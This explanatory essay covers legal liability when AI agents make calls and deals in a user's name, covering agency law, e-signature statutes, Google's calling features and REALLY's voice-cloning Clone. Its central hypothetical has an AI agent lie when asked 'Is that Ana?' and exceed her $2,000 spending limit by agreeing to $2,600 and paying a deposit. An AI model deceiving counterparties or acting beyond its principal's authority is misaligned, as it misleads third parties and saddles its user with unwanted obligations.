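# Liability When AI Agents Speak or Transact in a Person's Voice

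## How the law treats someone who speaks for someone else

Agency law determines when one person's words or acts legally count as another's. It lets a company buy and sell through its staff, a homeowner sell through a broker, and an elderly patient deal with a hospital through a son or daughter. The rules come mostly from court decisions. American lawyers usually cite them from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of those decisions published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers. A Restatement is not a statute, but courts follow it often enough that its wording is the common starting point.

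The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship of trust between two persons. One person, the principal, shows that he or she wants the other, the legal agent, to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the legal agent agrees.

AI agents now do some of this work. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal and takes its own steps toward it, such as placing a phone call. Current products can call a business, negotiate and pay. Some speak in a cloned voice, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular real person. In such a call, the principal is usually the user, the provider is the company that supplies the AI agent, and the counterparty is the person or business on the other end of the line. The AI agent has no legal standing of its own, so it cannot own money, owe a debt or appear in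 court.

If the deal goes wrong, the outcome depends on three questions: whether the agreement binds the principal, who, if anyone, had a duty to tell the counterparty that the caller was software, and who bears the loss if the counterparty relied on a false impression. The first question is the oldest, and agency law has established rules for answering it when the go-between is human.

### Four ways to bind another person

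Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a US law textbook, lists four grounds on which a contract can bind someone when another person made it in their name: actual authority, apparent authority, ratification and estoppel.

Actual authority is power that the principal really gave. Under § 2.01 of the Restatement, the legal agent must reasonably believe, when acting, that the principal wants the act done, and that belief must rest on what the principal said or did toward the legal agent. The power covers whatever the task needs, so a driver whom a firm sends across the country with a package may buy petrol on the firm's account even if nobody mentioned petrol. It does not cover acts that a reasonable person would recognize as unauthorized. An assistant who is given $5 to buy coffee and buys a $12,000 espresso machine on the employer's account probably had no authority to buy the machine.

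Courts can draw this line finely. In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises* (2009), a case in the same textbook, Frank Koricic had for years signed medical papers for his mother, who read little English. When she entered a nursing home, he signed the admission papers, including an optional agreement to arbitrate any dispute. The Nebraska Supreme Court held that he had authority to sign the papers the home required but not the arbitration agreement, because admission did not depend on it.

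Under section 2.03, a speaker has apparent authority when the counterparty reasonably believes that the speaker has power to act for the principal, and that belief traces back to something the principal said or did. Suppose a shop owner puts a nephew in charge of the till and privately forbids discounts. If the nephew gives a customer 10 per cent off, the customer keeps the bargain. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual and apparent authority both require a reasonable belief, but actual authority depends on the legal agent's belief and apparent authority on the third party's.

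A company can be bound by a promise its representative had no permission to make. *Agency Law in Cyberspace* gives the example of *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917). Its author, DeMott, is a Duke law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement of Agency. In *Kidd*, a record company's representative was allowed to hire singers for promotional recitals only if their pay depended on the takings, but promised them unconditional fees, which were normal in the music trade. The court held the company liable because nothing about the job would have led a singer to suspect such an unusual limit.

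DeMott sees a recurring pattern of "a careless principal and a credulous third party, linked by a devious agent", and *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006) is an example. Albert Arillotta bought scrap railcars from CSX by email, took them away and paid with a cheque for $115,757.36 that bounced. CSX sued Recovery Express, whose only visible act had been to give Arillotta an email address at its domain, and lost. The court ruled that the address showed some connection with the company, but not that he had authority to buy on its behalf. Otherwise, every employee with a company address, "down to the night watchman", could sign contracts like the president.

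The legal agent's own claims are never enough to establish apparent agency. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, tells jurors that the relationship cannot arise solely from the supposed legal agent's acts. It also requires that the person relied on the principal's conduct to their detriment, a condition that does not appear in § 2.03.

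Under § 2.05, estoppel can make people liable for a deal even if they gave no sign that anyone could act for them. The counterparty must have justifiably changed position, usually by spending money, in the belief that the deal was on the person's account. The counterparty must also show that the person either caused the belief, deliberately or carelessly, or knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. For example, a landlord might watch a stranger collect deposits in the landlord's name and say nothing. A counterparty who has spent and given up nothing cannot use the rule. States do not always separate estoppel from apparent authority. *Ostensible authority defined*, a section of South Dakota's code, treats a belief that the principal allows "by want of ordinary care" as a form of authority.

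Ratification is the acceptance of an act that was unauthorized when it was done, and the law then treats the act as if it had been authorized all along. A brother who discovers that his sister has bought a sofa in his name, and who keeps the sofa, has ratified the purchase. The law limits whose acts a person can ratify. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* reports a suit over an advertising text message, in which the plaintiff argued that five companies had ratified the sender's conduct. The court rejected the argument because the sender was not the companies' legal agent and did not claim to be.

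Section 2.04 of the Restatement makes employers liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their work, but it is little help in deciding whether a contract exists.

### Is an AI agent a tool or something like a legal agent?

Software falls outside the legal definition of agency because agency requires two persons. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* explains that the Restatement defines a person as an individual, a government body, or an organisation or other entity that can hold rights and owe duties. This includes companies but not animals, and the Restatement's notes cite an armed-robbery case in which the court classed a dog as the robber's instrument. Comment e to § 1.04 treats programs the same way: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Kleinberger (2011), a textbook writer, holds that a machine cannot be a legal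 agent even when it serves as a go-between.

DeMott compares such a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine, and argues that if it malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the consequences for the user are the same as for any other broken instrument. An employer is not liable for what an employee does on a "frolic", the old legal word for a private errand during work, but a program has no private errands, so its user cannot escape liability on that ground.

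Agency law is more favourable to the principal, who can refuse a deal that the legal agent had neither actual nor apparent authority to make, unless estoppel or ratification applies. This is workable because a human agent who exceeds their authority has to pay. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a legal agent who may spend up to $100 on posting a document but spends $150, and so owes the principal the $50 difference. A counterparty whose deal is refused may also have a claim against the legal agent, under a rule called the warranty of authority. Software cannot pay the principal or the counterparty. A rule that gave AI agents the status of legal agents and changed nothing else would therefore give users a new defence and leave some counterparties with nobody to sue.

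Scholars have argued over this since the early 1990s. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025, published in the *Notre Dame Law Review* in 2026) collects the positions in a long footnote and describes an apparent consensus that AI agents are not legal agents today. The footnote also shows that comment e had thin support, since the comment cited a single article and passed over earlier work that disagreed. Fischer had argued in 1997 that someone who uses a computer as they would a human go-between should get the same legal treatment. Scherer later pointed out that agency law has always dealt with go-betweens who use discretion and sometimes defy their instructions, a description that fits an AI agent better than a fax machine. On the other side, Bellia argued that a relationship between a person and a bot would be unrecognisable as agency, and Bayern argued that agency law would complicate cases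 the courts can handle without it.

Chopra and White suggested that the case for agency doctrine gets stronger as an AI agent's autonomy increases, and Kolt raises this scale in a footnote as a possible way to reconcile the camps. The same footnote gives Chesterman's objection that the doctrine stops being useful exactly where autonomy is greatest. A principal is not liable for acts beyond the legal agent's authority, so the most unpredictable AI agents would cause the most losses that nobody is liable for. This is a serious problem for using the scale to decide who pays, but less of a problem for using it to interpret instructions, since somebody has to decide what "find me a caterer" permits however the law classifies the software.

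Powell would go further and recognise autonomous systems as persons for the purposes of agency law. Powell argues that the drafters had in mind simple programs that follow fixed steps, whereas autonomous systems plan and handle situations they weren't programmed for, and that the words "at present" leave room for change. Today's AI agents plainly fit Powell's description. But autonomy answers only part of the objection in comment e, because the Restatement's test is the capacity to hold rights and owe duties, and greater autonomy does not give a program that capacity or a bank account. Powell's fallback is to put the system in control of a limited liability company with no human members, though Powell concedes that any state legislature could block this by amending its company law.

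Others use agency law without claiming that it applies. Kolt uses it to analyze four problems: what the AI agent knows and the user does not, how much discretion it has, whose interests it serves, and what it may delegate to others. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reject direct application and read the doctrine as a list of harms that engineers can address with software controls. They rely mainly on the application programming interface, the fixed channel through which one program may ask another to do something, because it restricts what an AI agent can do in the first place. This control works when the AI agent is dealing with a website. A phone call to a small business has no such channel, and the person who answers may agree to anything the caller proposes. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, a commentator's proposal, would apply agency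 law to AI agents and update it over time.

Practising lawyers already apply the terms of agency law to AI agents. Frankfurt Kurnit, a US law firm, expects courts to look for express authority in a user's commands, settings and permission toggles, and for implied authority in the user's habit of letting the AI agent do a kind of task without stepping in. The firm also notes that an AI provider can be a legal agent because it is a company, while its software cannot. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday, which supplied employers with AI screening tools, had acted as the employers' legal agent.

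Nearly all of this debate takes place within Anglo-American law. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the literature, criticises the debate for leaving out civil-law countries and other legal traditions.

### Electronic agents in US statutes

Around 2000, legislators worried that a court might refuse to enforce an online contract because no human had acted for one of the parties when it was made. Congress addressed this in the E-SIGN Act, which defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to one, without review by an individual at the time. The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks this wording is broad enough to cover modern AI agents, and it is hard to read it any other way.

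15 U.S.C. § 7001(h) bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, so long as the electronic agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". This removes only the objection that no human was involved. The Act gives no test for when a program's act is attributable to a particular person, and Baker McKenzie reads the clause as leaving courts to decide when attribution is appropriate.

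The signature rules also depend on a person's intent. Under the Act's definitions, reproduced by OpenJurist, an electronic signature may be an "electronic sound", so a spoken yes could qualify if a person makes or adopts it with the intent to sign. When a program produces the voice, someone still has to determine whose intent it expressed.

State law has a parallel text in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, or UETA, a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) offered to all the states. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Its § 14, which appears in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Statutes 2025* (2025), makes three statements:

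1. Two electronic agents can form a contract with each other even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did or the terms that resulted.
2. An electronic agent and an individual can form a contract. This includes the case where the individual does something that he or she is free to refuse and has reason to know will lead the electronic agent to complete the deal.
3. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

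The second statement fits a phone call between an AI agent and a person. Its example describes an individual who knows they are dealing with a machine, as a website shopper does. The word "including" suggests that contracts can arise in other ways, though the text does not address an individual who believes that the machine is a person. UETA § 10 provides a partial rule for mistakes in automated deals.

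UETA's official commentary, which DeMott cites, calls an electronic agent a machine and the tool of the person who uses it, which suggests that the agent's acts are attributable to that person. The drafters were writing in 1999 about software that followed its settings, but they also foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", in a comment that TinyFish, a company-run site, quotes.

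"Legally attributable" can be read in two ways. On the tool reading, whatever the program does is the user's act, even if it exceeds a private spending limit. On the authority reading, the program's act is the user's only so far as the user allowed it or led the counterparty to think so. The readings agree when an AI agent stays within its instructions but differ on deals that exceed them, which are the deals most likely to reach court. Frankfurt Kurnit regards it as unsettled when a consumer's AI agent binds the consumer, and expects the answer to depend on what the consumer delegated, how the consumer set up the software and what confirmations it asked for.

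Current protocols can prove that an AI agent exists and that a system gave it access, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority it used. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "legal attribution gap". For example, a successful card payment proves that the payment system accepted the card, but not that the cardholder agreed to the price.

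Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim for harm by arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. Baker McKenzie notes that they may still dispute causation, foreseeability and the claimant's share of the fault. The statute applies to claims for harm, so it does not determine whether a contract was formed.

### Ana's call

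A hypothetical call shows how these rules apply. Ana tells her AI agent to hire a caterer for at most $2,000. The AI agent calls Ben, a caterer, on his mobile, speaking in a clone of Ana's voice. Ben asks, "Is that Ana?" and the AI agent says yes. It agrees to a price of $2,600 and pays a $500 deposit from Ana's stored card. Ben spends $700 on food that he cannot reuse, and would have to spend another $800 to finish the job. The next day Ana refuses the deal. Ben cannot find another booking for that date.

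Ben's potential loss can be measured in two ways. His reliance loss is the $700 he spent because he believed the deal was valid. His lost profit would be $1,100, the $2,600 price less $1,500 in costs. He holds the $500 deposit, and Ana doesn't want to go through with the deal it secured.

Ana's only instruction about money was the $2,000 limit, and the agreed price is $600 over it. Ben had no way of knowing about the limit. Ana never spoke to him, but he heard a copy of her voice, and the card was hers. A court would have to decide whether the voice and the card are more like the email address in *CSX*, which showed only a connection, or the position in which Edison had placed its representative.

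The yes is harder to classify because apparent authority depends on what the counterparty believed about the speaker's power to act for someone else, and Ben thought he was talking to Ana herself. If he had been dealing with a human assistant, or with an AI agent that disclosed what it was, he could have asked how much Ana was willing to pay, or asked that she confirm the price before he bought the food.

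## Google's calling assistant: an AI agent that announces itself

Google first showed software that phones businesses in May 2018. On stage at its developer conference, the company had its Google Assistant call a real salon and book an appointment in natural-sounding speech, as MacRumors (2019) recalled. Google named the system Duplex. The voice paused and said "uh-huh", which TechRadar, in *Android user?*, described as a way to make the person who answered believe that a human was calling. Critics asked whether a machine should phone people without telling them what it was. Google then confirmed that Duplex would identify itself at the start of each call, according to TechRadar's *What is Google Duplex?*

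By March 2019, owners of Google's Pixel phones could use Duplex to book restaurant tables in 43 states. Fortune (2019) listed the exceptions as Indiana, Kentucky, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana, Nebraska and Texas, and a Google spokesperson told the magazine that the company wanted to respect state and local laws. Google now makes these calls in Kentucky and Texas but still stays out of the other five states, which limits its legal risk there.

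An early model trained on restaurant bookings needed many new examples before it could handle another kind of business. Google's current system works from a written description of the task, including the alternatives the user would accept. The limits on what the software may agree to therefore come much more from the user's instructions than they did in 2018.

On July 16, 2025, Google began offering calls through its search engine in 45 states to check prices and availability rather than make bookings, as PYMNTS reported in *Google Adds AI-Powered Local Business Calling to Search*. A user who searches for pet groomers can choose "Have AI check pricing", enter the dog's breed and the services wanted, and receive answers from several groomers by text or email. In November 2025 Google (2025) published instructions for similar calls to check whether shops have a product in stock. In May 2026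 it announced an expansion to home repair, beauty and pet care.

On September 24, 2026, Google launched Call for Me for the Pixel 11. The feature places calls from the user's own phone number. On November 17, Google added business calls to Tasks, the part of its Gemini app that carries out errands.

### One call, step by step

Adults in the US with a personal Google account can currently use Tasks to have Gemini phone a restaurant and book a table. Gemini calls only verified US businesses. Before dialling, it shows the user the restaurant's number and the information it will pass on, according to GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026). The user can then add instructions. For example, a user who asked for a table at seven can add that 7:30 would also work, or that they don't want an outdoor table.

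The person who answers hears that Google's AI assistant is calling on a recorded line. Price-check calls open in much the same way, with an announcement that an automated system from Google is speaking on behalf of a user, as Thubron reported in *Hate calling businesses?*

The assistant then gives the restaurant the details it needs for the booking, such as preferred time, type of service and party size, according to Google's help page for businesses. Chen (2026) reports in *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling* that, with Call for Me, Gemini can also share personal details that the user has approved, such as a name or a booking reference.

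If the host offers 7:30 and the user has approved 7:30, Gemini may accept. If the host asks for something outside the plan, Gemini ends the call and reports back. It cannot give a card number or pay over the phone, so it always refers requests for a deposit to the user. Afterwards the user can read a summary and a transcript. GeekRadar recommends reading them closely when the restaurant could offer only a place on the waiting list.

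A restaurant that does not want these calls can say so during one, with words such as "Please stop calling my business." It can also switch off "Bookings and inquiries from customers" in the settings of its Google Business Profile, the listing it manages on Google Search and Maps. Google warns that its staff may still phone occasionally to confirm business information.

### How the design limits liability

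A caller that introduces itself as Google's AI assistant, in a voice that belongs to no customer, would give Ben no reason to mistake it for Ana, as he did when her AI agent called. He might still want to know whether Ana had agreed to the price, and he could insist on hearing it from her before he bought the food. If he bought it without asking her, he would find it harder to prove the justified belief that estoppel requires.

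Disclosure also helps the business. A host who hears the announcement and then confirms a table knows the caller is a machine, which is the case UETA § 14 most clearly covers. The user would have a weak argument later that no contract could form because software made the call.

The approved plan works like a written mandate. If Ana had told Gemini to spend at most $2,000, it should have ended the call when Ben quoted $2,600 and returned the decision to her. There would have been no deposit, and Ben would have had no reason to buy the food. If a dispute arose, the plan would be evidence of the actual authority Ana gave Gemini, and the transcript would show what Gemini agreed to.

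The approved plan gives a phone call some of the control that Desai and Riedl seek from programming interfaces, but that control is weaker because the model has to detect, during a live conversation, that a request falls outside the plan. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), Josh Woodward, the Google vice president responsible for the Gemini app, conceded at the November launch that the company had not eliminated all mistakes.

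If Gemini wrongly accepted the $2,600, the announcement would do little for Ana, because Ben would learn from it that he was dealing with software but nothing about her limit. On the tool reading of "legally attributable", she would be bound. On the authority reading, Ben would have to point to something Ana did that made the higher price look approved, and she only sent Google's assistant to hire a caterer.

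Calls that only ask a question carry the least risk. When a groomer quotes a price, the user has not promised anything. The user is more likely than the business to lose out, and might drive across town for a product that the summary wrongly listed as in stock. Google warns users of the price-check feature that AI responses may include mistakes.

### Bookings and orders

Unlike answering a question, taking a booking commits a business to holding a table or service slot that it could have given to another customer. In Woodward's example, Gemini phoned the two nearest dealerships at once to arrange a service for the family's 2019 Honda Odyssey, waited through the hold music and booked a time in under five minutes. Calling both at once is convenient for the customer, but if both garages offered a slot and the AI agent accepted both, one of them would be keeping a place for a car that never came.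 The loss would usually be too small to justify a lawsuit, so the garage would bear it.

Fees are a harder case because the bar on payment keeps the AI agent from reading out a card number but does not by itself rule out a booking with a cancellation charge. Suppose a host mentions a no-show charge of $25 a head, and the AI agent confirms the table anyway. By the logic of *Koricic*, the nursing-home case, a charge that the restaurant imposes on every booking is more likely to bind the user than an add-on the user could have declined. The user could still challenge a charge that the plan never mentioned.

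TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026) includes placing orders among the uses of Call for Me, while Chen reports that the feature cannot complete financial transactions. Both can be true if the customer pays on collection. The restaurant would then have cooked the food before anyone paid, which would leave it in a position like Ben's, with less money at stake.

In early December 2026 Google offers these kinds of call:

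| Feature | Purpose of the call | Who can use it | Can it commit the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, availability and stock checks in Search | Gathers quotes, open times and stock levels | Signed-in adults in the US, except in five states | No |
| Booking and wait-time calls from Search and Maps | Books appointments and asks about queues | Customers in the US, except in five states | Yes, when it books |
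| Call for Me | Books, orders and checks stock from the user's own number | Pixel 11 owners in the US with a paid Gemini subscription and the test version of Google's phone app | Yes, but it cannot pay |
| Calls in Tasks | Books and makes enquiries | Eligible adults in the US, except in five states | Yes, within the approved plan, but it cannot pay |

Tasks is free in six countries, but its phone calls work only in the US, according to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026). In mid-November, Google also began letting Ask Maps, a feature of its map service, find appointments and call local businesses (Southern, 2026, *Google's Ask Maps Starts Finding Appointments & Calling Businesses*). Gemini can buy goods too, but through an online checkout with its own spending controls.

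### Unwanted calls and the opt-out

Thubron expected businesses to dislike a stream of automated enquiries that never turn into bookings. As early as 2018, a commentary in The Verge argued that customers who never speak to a worker will find it easier to reschedule repeatedly or not turn up. These critics are journalists rather than business owners, and a test by Meta, one of Google's competitors, is better evidence of how businesses feel. Businesses began hanging up on Meta's similar service once they realized they were talking to an AI, according to TechSpot. Meta also tried having human contractors make some of the calls, but that failed too, partly over privacy. If disclosure makes businesses hang up, some providers may be tempted to leave it out.

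Call volume is a concern because calls take the user little effort. A person might phone two or three roofers, but one request to Google can produce calls to every suitable roofer nearby, and at most one will get the work. Google limits the number of calls for the same information and avoids calling late at night or early in the morning. The limit should keep ten people's questions about one shop's opening hours from becoming ten calls, but it is less clear that it helps a groomer when ten owners each want a price for a different dog. Google also caps how many calls each user can request, with a higher cap for paying subscribers.

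The other objection is that businesses are enrolled by default. A business that appears in Google's results can receive calls without having agreed to them, and must opt out to stop them. Google replies that the service is free, that it brings in customers and that a business can opt out by phone or in its settings. Google also lets a business refuse calls made for customers while still accepting Google's calls about its own listing.

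Businesses that opt out of the calls may lose customers. Liam Lytton, who runs a search consultancy in Vancouver, told Retail Insider in *When the first customer to call your business is an AI Assistant* that customers never learn of the businesses the system does not phone. He was describing firms with poor listings, but a firm that opts out would presumably be missing from the comparison too. Owners who dislike the calls may therefore put up with them. Their silence is not legal consent, which federal rules require in advance for many artificial-voice calls to mobile phones like Ben's.

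### Who is the caller?

When Google dials for a user, either Google or the user could legally be the caller. The federal robocall statute imposes duties on whoever "makes" or "initiates" a call but does not specify which of them that is. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the statute, set out a test based on who took the steps needed to place the call and whether anyone else was so involved that they should count as having initiated it.

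The FCC applied this test to phone apps that sent invitations by text message. It treated users of the TextMe app as the senders because they chose to invite people, chose whom to invite and pressed the button. It treated the company behind Glide as the sender because the app texted a user's whole contact list with little or no control by the user. Courts need not follow the FCC's reading, and the order predates AI agents that can hold a conversation, so applying it to Google is an inference.

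Under the test, Google is probably the caller for price checks, because the user only describes a need and Google picks the businesses, prepares the questions, dials and records. Calls through Tasks are closer to TextMe, since the user sees the number and approves the call, though Google still dials and supplies every spoken word. The case for treating the user as the caller is strongest with Call for Me, where the call comes from the user's own number and the user can follow a live transcript and take over. Google is plainly the caller when it phones businesses for its own purposes, to confirm opening hours or map a company's phone menu.

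Whether Google or the user is the caller determines who needs the business's consent, and who pays if there was none. Google can pay damages, whereas a person who tapped a button to find a plumber may not know that any rule applied. It also determines how far a request to stop reaches. If each user is a separate caller, a restaurant that tells one user to stop has not told the others. Google's opt-out covers all its users at once, as it would if Google were the only caller.

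A diner who books through Google owes whatever the booking requires, even though Google placed the call. Google could also become a party to the booking if a court treated it as the diner's legal agent. Under § 6.02 of the Restatement, a legal agent who makes a contract for a principal without identifying that principal is also bound by the contract, unless the legal agent and the counterparty agree otherwise. An announcement that the call is "on behalf of a user" reveals that there is a principal but not who it is. Google therefore has its own reason to give the restaurant the diner's name before the host confirms the table.

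## REALLY Clone: an AI agent with the subscriber's voice and number

REALLY, a phone company in Austin, Texas, that sells mobile service over T-Mobile's network, is building an AI agent called Clone. Clone makes and answers calls in a copy of the subscriber's voice and from the subscriber's real number, whereas Google's calling assistant introduces itself in a voice that belongs to nobody. REALLY announced Clone in April 2026. TelecomTV's *Really Wireless becomes world's first AI-native cell carrier* reproduces the announcement, and Austin Startups lists a PCMag item about the feature dated April 15.

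REALLY promised a beta test within weeks. On May 12 Clone was still in beta, according to Android Authority's *This T-Mobile MVNO is building a voice clone* (2026), and REALLY's phone plans started at $50 a month. REALLY had thousands of subscribers, according to its announcement. Adam Lyons, the founder and chief executive, told Fierce Network that he hopes for a million by the end of 2027 (*T-Mobile MVNO REALLY bets on AI clone to take the boring calls*).

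To set up Clone, a subscriber installs an app, chooses which calls it should answer, screen or send to voicemail, and records a few minutes of speech for the model to copy. PhoneArena's *This MVNO, powered by T-Mobile, clones your voice* lists these steps and adds that the subscriber gets a summary of everything Clone does. The listed rules cover only incoming calls, so limits on spending and on what Clone may agree to when it calls someone have to come from the instructions for each errand.

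The launch tasks include booking appointments and restaurant tables, waiting on hold with airlines and hotels, and cancelling subscriptions. Ana's call, with its negotiated price and card payment, goes further, but cancelling a subscription can raise the same problem. A company's retention staff usually begin by asking whether they are speaking to the account holder, and they often offer a discount in return for another year. If Clone says it is the account holder and accepts the offer, the company will believe that a customer who wanted to leave has agreed to stay.

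In a company-supplied article on VentureBeat, REALLY argues that rival services depend on call forwarding or second numbers, while a carrier can use the subscriber's actual line. It can also draw on call history and location, which carriers hold by law. Because the call comes from Ana's own line, anyone who has saved her number will see her name on the screen before hearing her voice.

Neither the announcement nor PhoneArena's list of steps mentions telling the other person that the voice is synthetic. REALLY may yet add a notice, as competitors that offer cloned voices have done. OpenCall, an iPhone app, also clones the user's voice and can display the user's own number, but it opens every call with a notice that the call is AI-assisted and being transcribed, according to App Store's *OpenCall* listing. Truecaller, a spam-blocking app, has let paying users answer calls in a cloned voice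 since 2024. Users who choose that option cannot rewrite the greeting, so callers learn that they have reached a digital version, according to Android Authority's *Truecaller's AI assistant can now clone your voice to answer calls* (2024). Ana's AI agent gave no such notice and lied when Ben asked.

### Would Ben have noticed?

Apparent authority and estoppel protect only people whose mistake was reasonable, so Ben's position depends partly on how well ordinary listeners can spot a clone. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, copied the voices of 220 speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, and recruited 604 listeners online. About half the listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both, without being told that some voices might be artificial. The median listener answered "same"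 for every pair of genuine clips from one speaker and for 83 per cent of pairs that combined a genuine clip with a clone of the same speaker. For pairs of different people with similar voices, the median was 11 per cent, so the listeners were not simply answering "same" to everything.

The remaining 300 listeners knew they might hear AI and judged one clip at a time. They identified 61 per cent of the clones and mistook a third of the real people for AI.

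In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) made clones from about four minutes of speech, roughly what REALLY asks for. Fifty listeners judged 58 per cent of the clones and 62 per cent of the real recordings to be human, a difference that could be due to chance. Another fifty, who also heard synthetic voices modelled on no particular person, judged 39 per cent of those to be human, compared with 70 per cent of the clones and 72 per cent of the real voices. Listeners therefore found clones much harder to detect than invented voices. The researchers had edited out breaths and regenerated flawed clips, which a live product cannot do.

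In a larger study, *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners heard a clone and a real recording of the same speaker as two different people in 41 per cent of responses. They made the same mistake in 31 per cent of responses when both recordings were real, so cloning accounts for only about ten percentage points.

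A clone's resemblance to the principal matters when the counterparty knows the principal, as a bank or a relative might. Ben has never heard Ana speak, so the clone only has to sound human. Even familiarity with a voice is not a dependable defence. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, reviewed 12 earlier studies. Listeners' accuracy was between 60 and 80 per cent in five of them and lower in several others. In one of the studies with lower accuracy, people who knew a professor recognized a clone of the professor's voice only 37 per cent of the time.

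Ben may also have been busy when the phone rang. Gohsen and colleagues had 30 people judge clips of newsreaders while doing a light memory task, and the task did not generally make their judgments worse, though the sample was small. Warning people does not seem to help much. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in which listeners caught 73 per cent of fakes and did only slightly better after hearing examples.

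All of this evidence comes from recordings, which averaged five seconds in the study by Barrington and colleagues and twelve in Tang and Groh's. A phone call lasts longer, and the caller has to respond. None of the conversational systems tested in *Human or Machine?* (2026) passed as human, partly because they were poor at understanding and reasoning about the conversation. Teng Ren, whose company AI Rudder sells a calling service named CALL-E, describes one such failure in LiveNews.co.nz's *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone Calls* (2026). A restaurant host murmurs "mm-hmm" to agree, the AI agent stops as though she had asked something, and she realizes that the caller is an AI. Ren sells a product meant to fix this problem, and newer systems may stumble less. A court would still have to find out how Ana's call sounded. If it went smoothly, the experiments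 suggest that most people in Ben's place would have made the same mistake.

### Ben thinks he is talking to Ana

Apparent authority fits this call badly because Ben thinks he is talking to Ana herself, not to an agent. A judge could stretch the rule to cover the call. If Ben believes the speaker is Ana, he also believes the speaker can commit her, and that belief comes from the voice, number and card she supplied. But the judge may not need to stretch the rule.

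A simpler approach treats the agent's words as Ana's own. In US contract law, people commit themselves by what their conduct reasonably conveys, if they meant to act that way and had reason to know how others would take it. Ana meant her AI agent to call a caterer and make a deal. She also had reason to know that a caterer who heard her voice would think she was speaking.

Courts faced a similar problem with the telegraph. In *Ayer v. Western Union* (1887), a seller in Maine offered laths, thin strips of wood for building, at $2.10 a thousand. The telegraph company dropped the "ten" and the buyer accepted at $2.00. The court held the seller to the lower price because he had chosen to use the telegraph, but let him recover the difference from the telegraph company. Some other courts refused to hold senders to garbled messages.

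Ana could reply that the telegraph company garbled a price the seller had set, whereas her AI agent agreed to a price she had ruled out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives her some support. It predicts that courts will treat an AI agent as the instrument of whoever deploys it, but on its account an order binds the deployer only if the instrument was "acting within scope", so her spending limit would matter again. Still, someone who lets a program improvise what it says has more reason to expect surprises than someone who sends a telegram.

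Estoppel fits Ben's mistake better than apparent authority does. Section 2.05 of the Restatement requires him to have believed that the deal was on Ana's account, which he did, but not that he was dealing with a go-between. He also changed position by spending $700. It would be harder to show that Ana was careless. She could argue that she used the product as its maker intended, while Ben could argue that she sent out a copy of her voice, with her card attached, that did not identify itself as a copy.

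The comparison with *CSX* helps Ben. Recovery Express had given the scrap buyer only an email address, while Ana supplied everything that made the call convincing. CSX could also have called Recovery Express to check. Ben did ask, and he had few other ways of finding out. Calling Ana's number back might not have helped, because a product like Clone also answers incoming calls in the subscriber's voice.

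Even if Ana was not careless, she may also be liable under § 2.05 if she learned of Ben's mistake and did nothing. Suppose the call ends at four, Ana reads the summary at six and Ben buys the food at eight the next morning. She had fourteen hours to call him. With a service such as OpenCall, which shows the user a live transcript and lets the user take over, she might have seen the AI agent agree to $2,600 and been able to interrupt.

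Ratification does not help Ben, because Ana refused the deal when she learned of it. If she had read the summary and then merely texted Ben the number of guests, she would have ratified the whole deal, because a person cannot ratify the catering and reject the price. Asking Ben to do the job for $2,000 would be a new offer, which he could turn down.

### The secret $2,000 limit

Because Ana set a limit, she gave no actual authority for a $2,600 deal. A record like Google's approved plan would help her prove that. CALL-E dials only after the user approves the exact plan, and OpenCall asks for a budget in advance. Such a record would help her more in a claim against the provider than against Ben, who never saw it.

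If the AI agent is Ana's tool, the limit is irrelevant to Ben. Similarly, a bidder who raises her hand at $2,600 has bought the painting, even if she had promised herself to stop at $2,000.

Agency law reaches a similar result through its rules on undisclosed principals. A principal is undisclosed when the counterparty doesn't know the agent is acting for anyone else. The classic case is *Watteau v Fenwick* (1893). A brewery owned a beerhouse that still had the manager's name over the door. The brewery had forbidden him to buy cigars, but he bought some on credit from Watteau, who had never heard of the brewery. The English court held the brewery liable because beerhouse managers ordinarily bought cigars.

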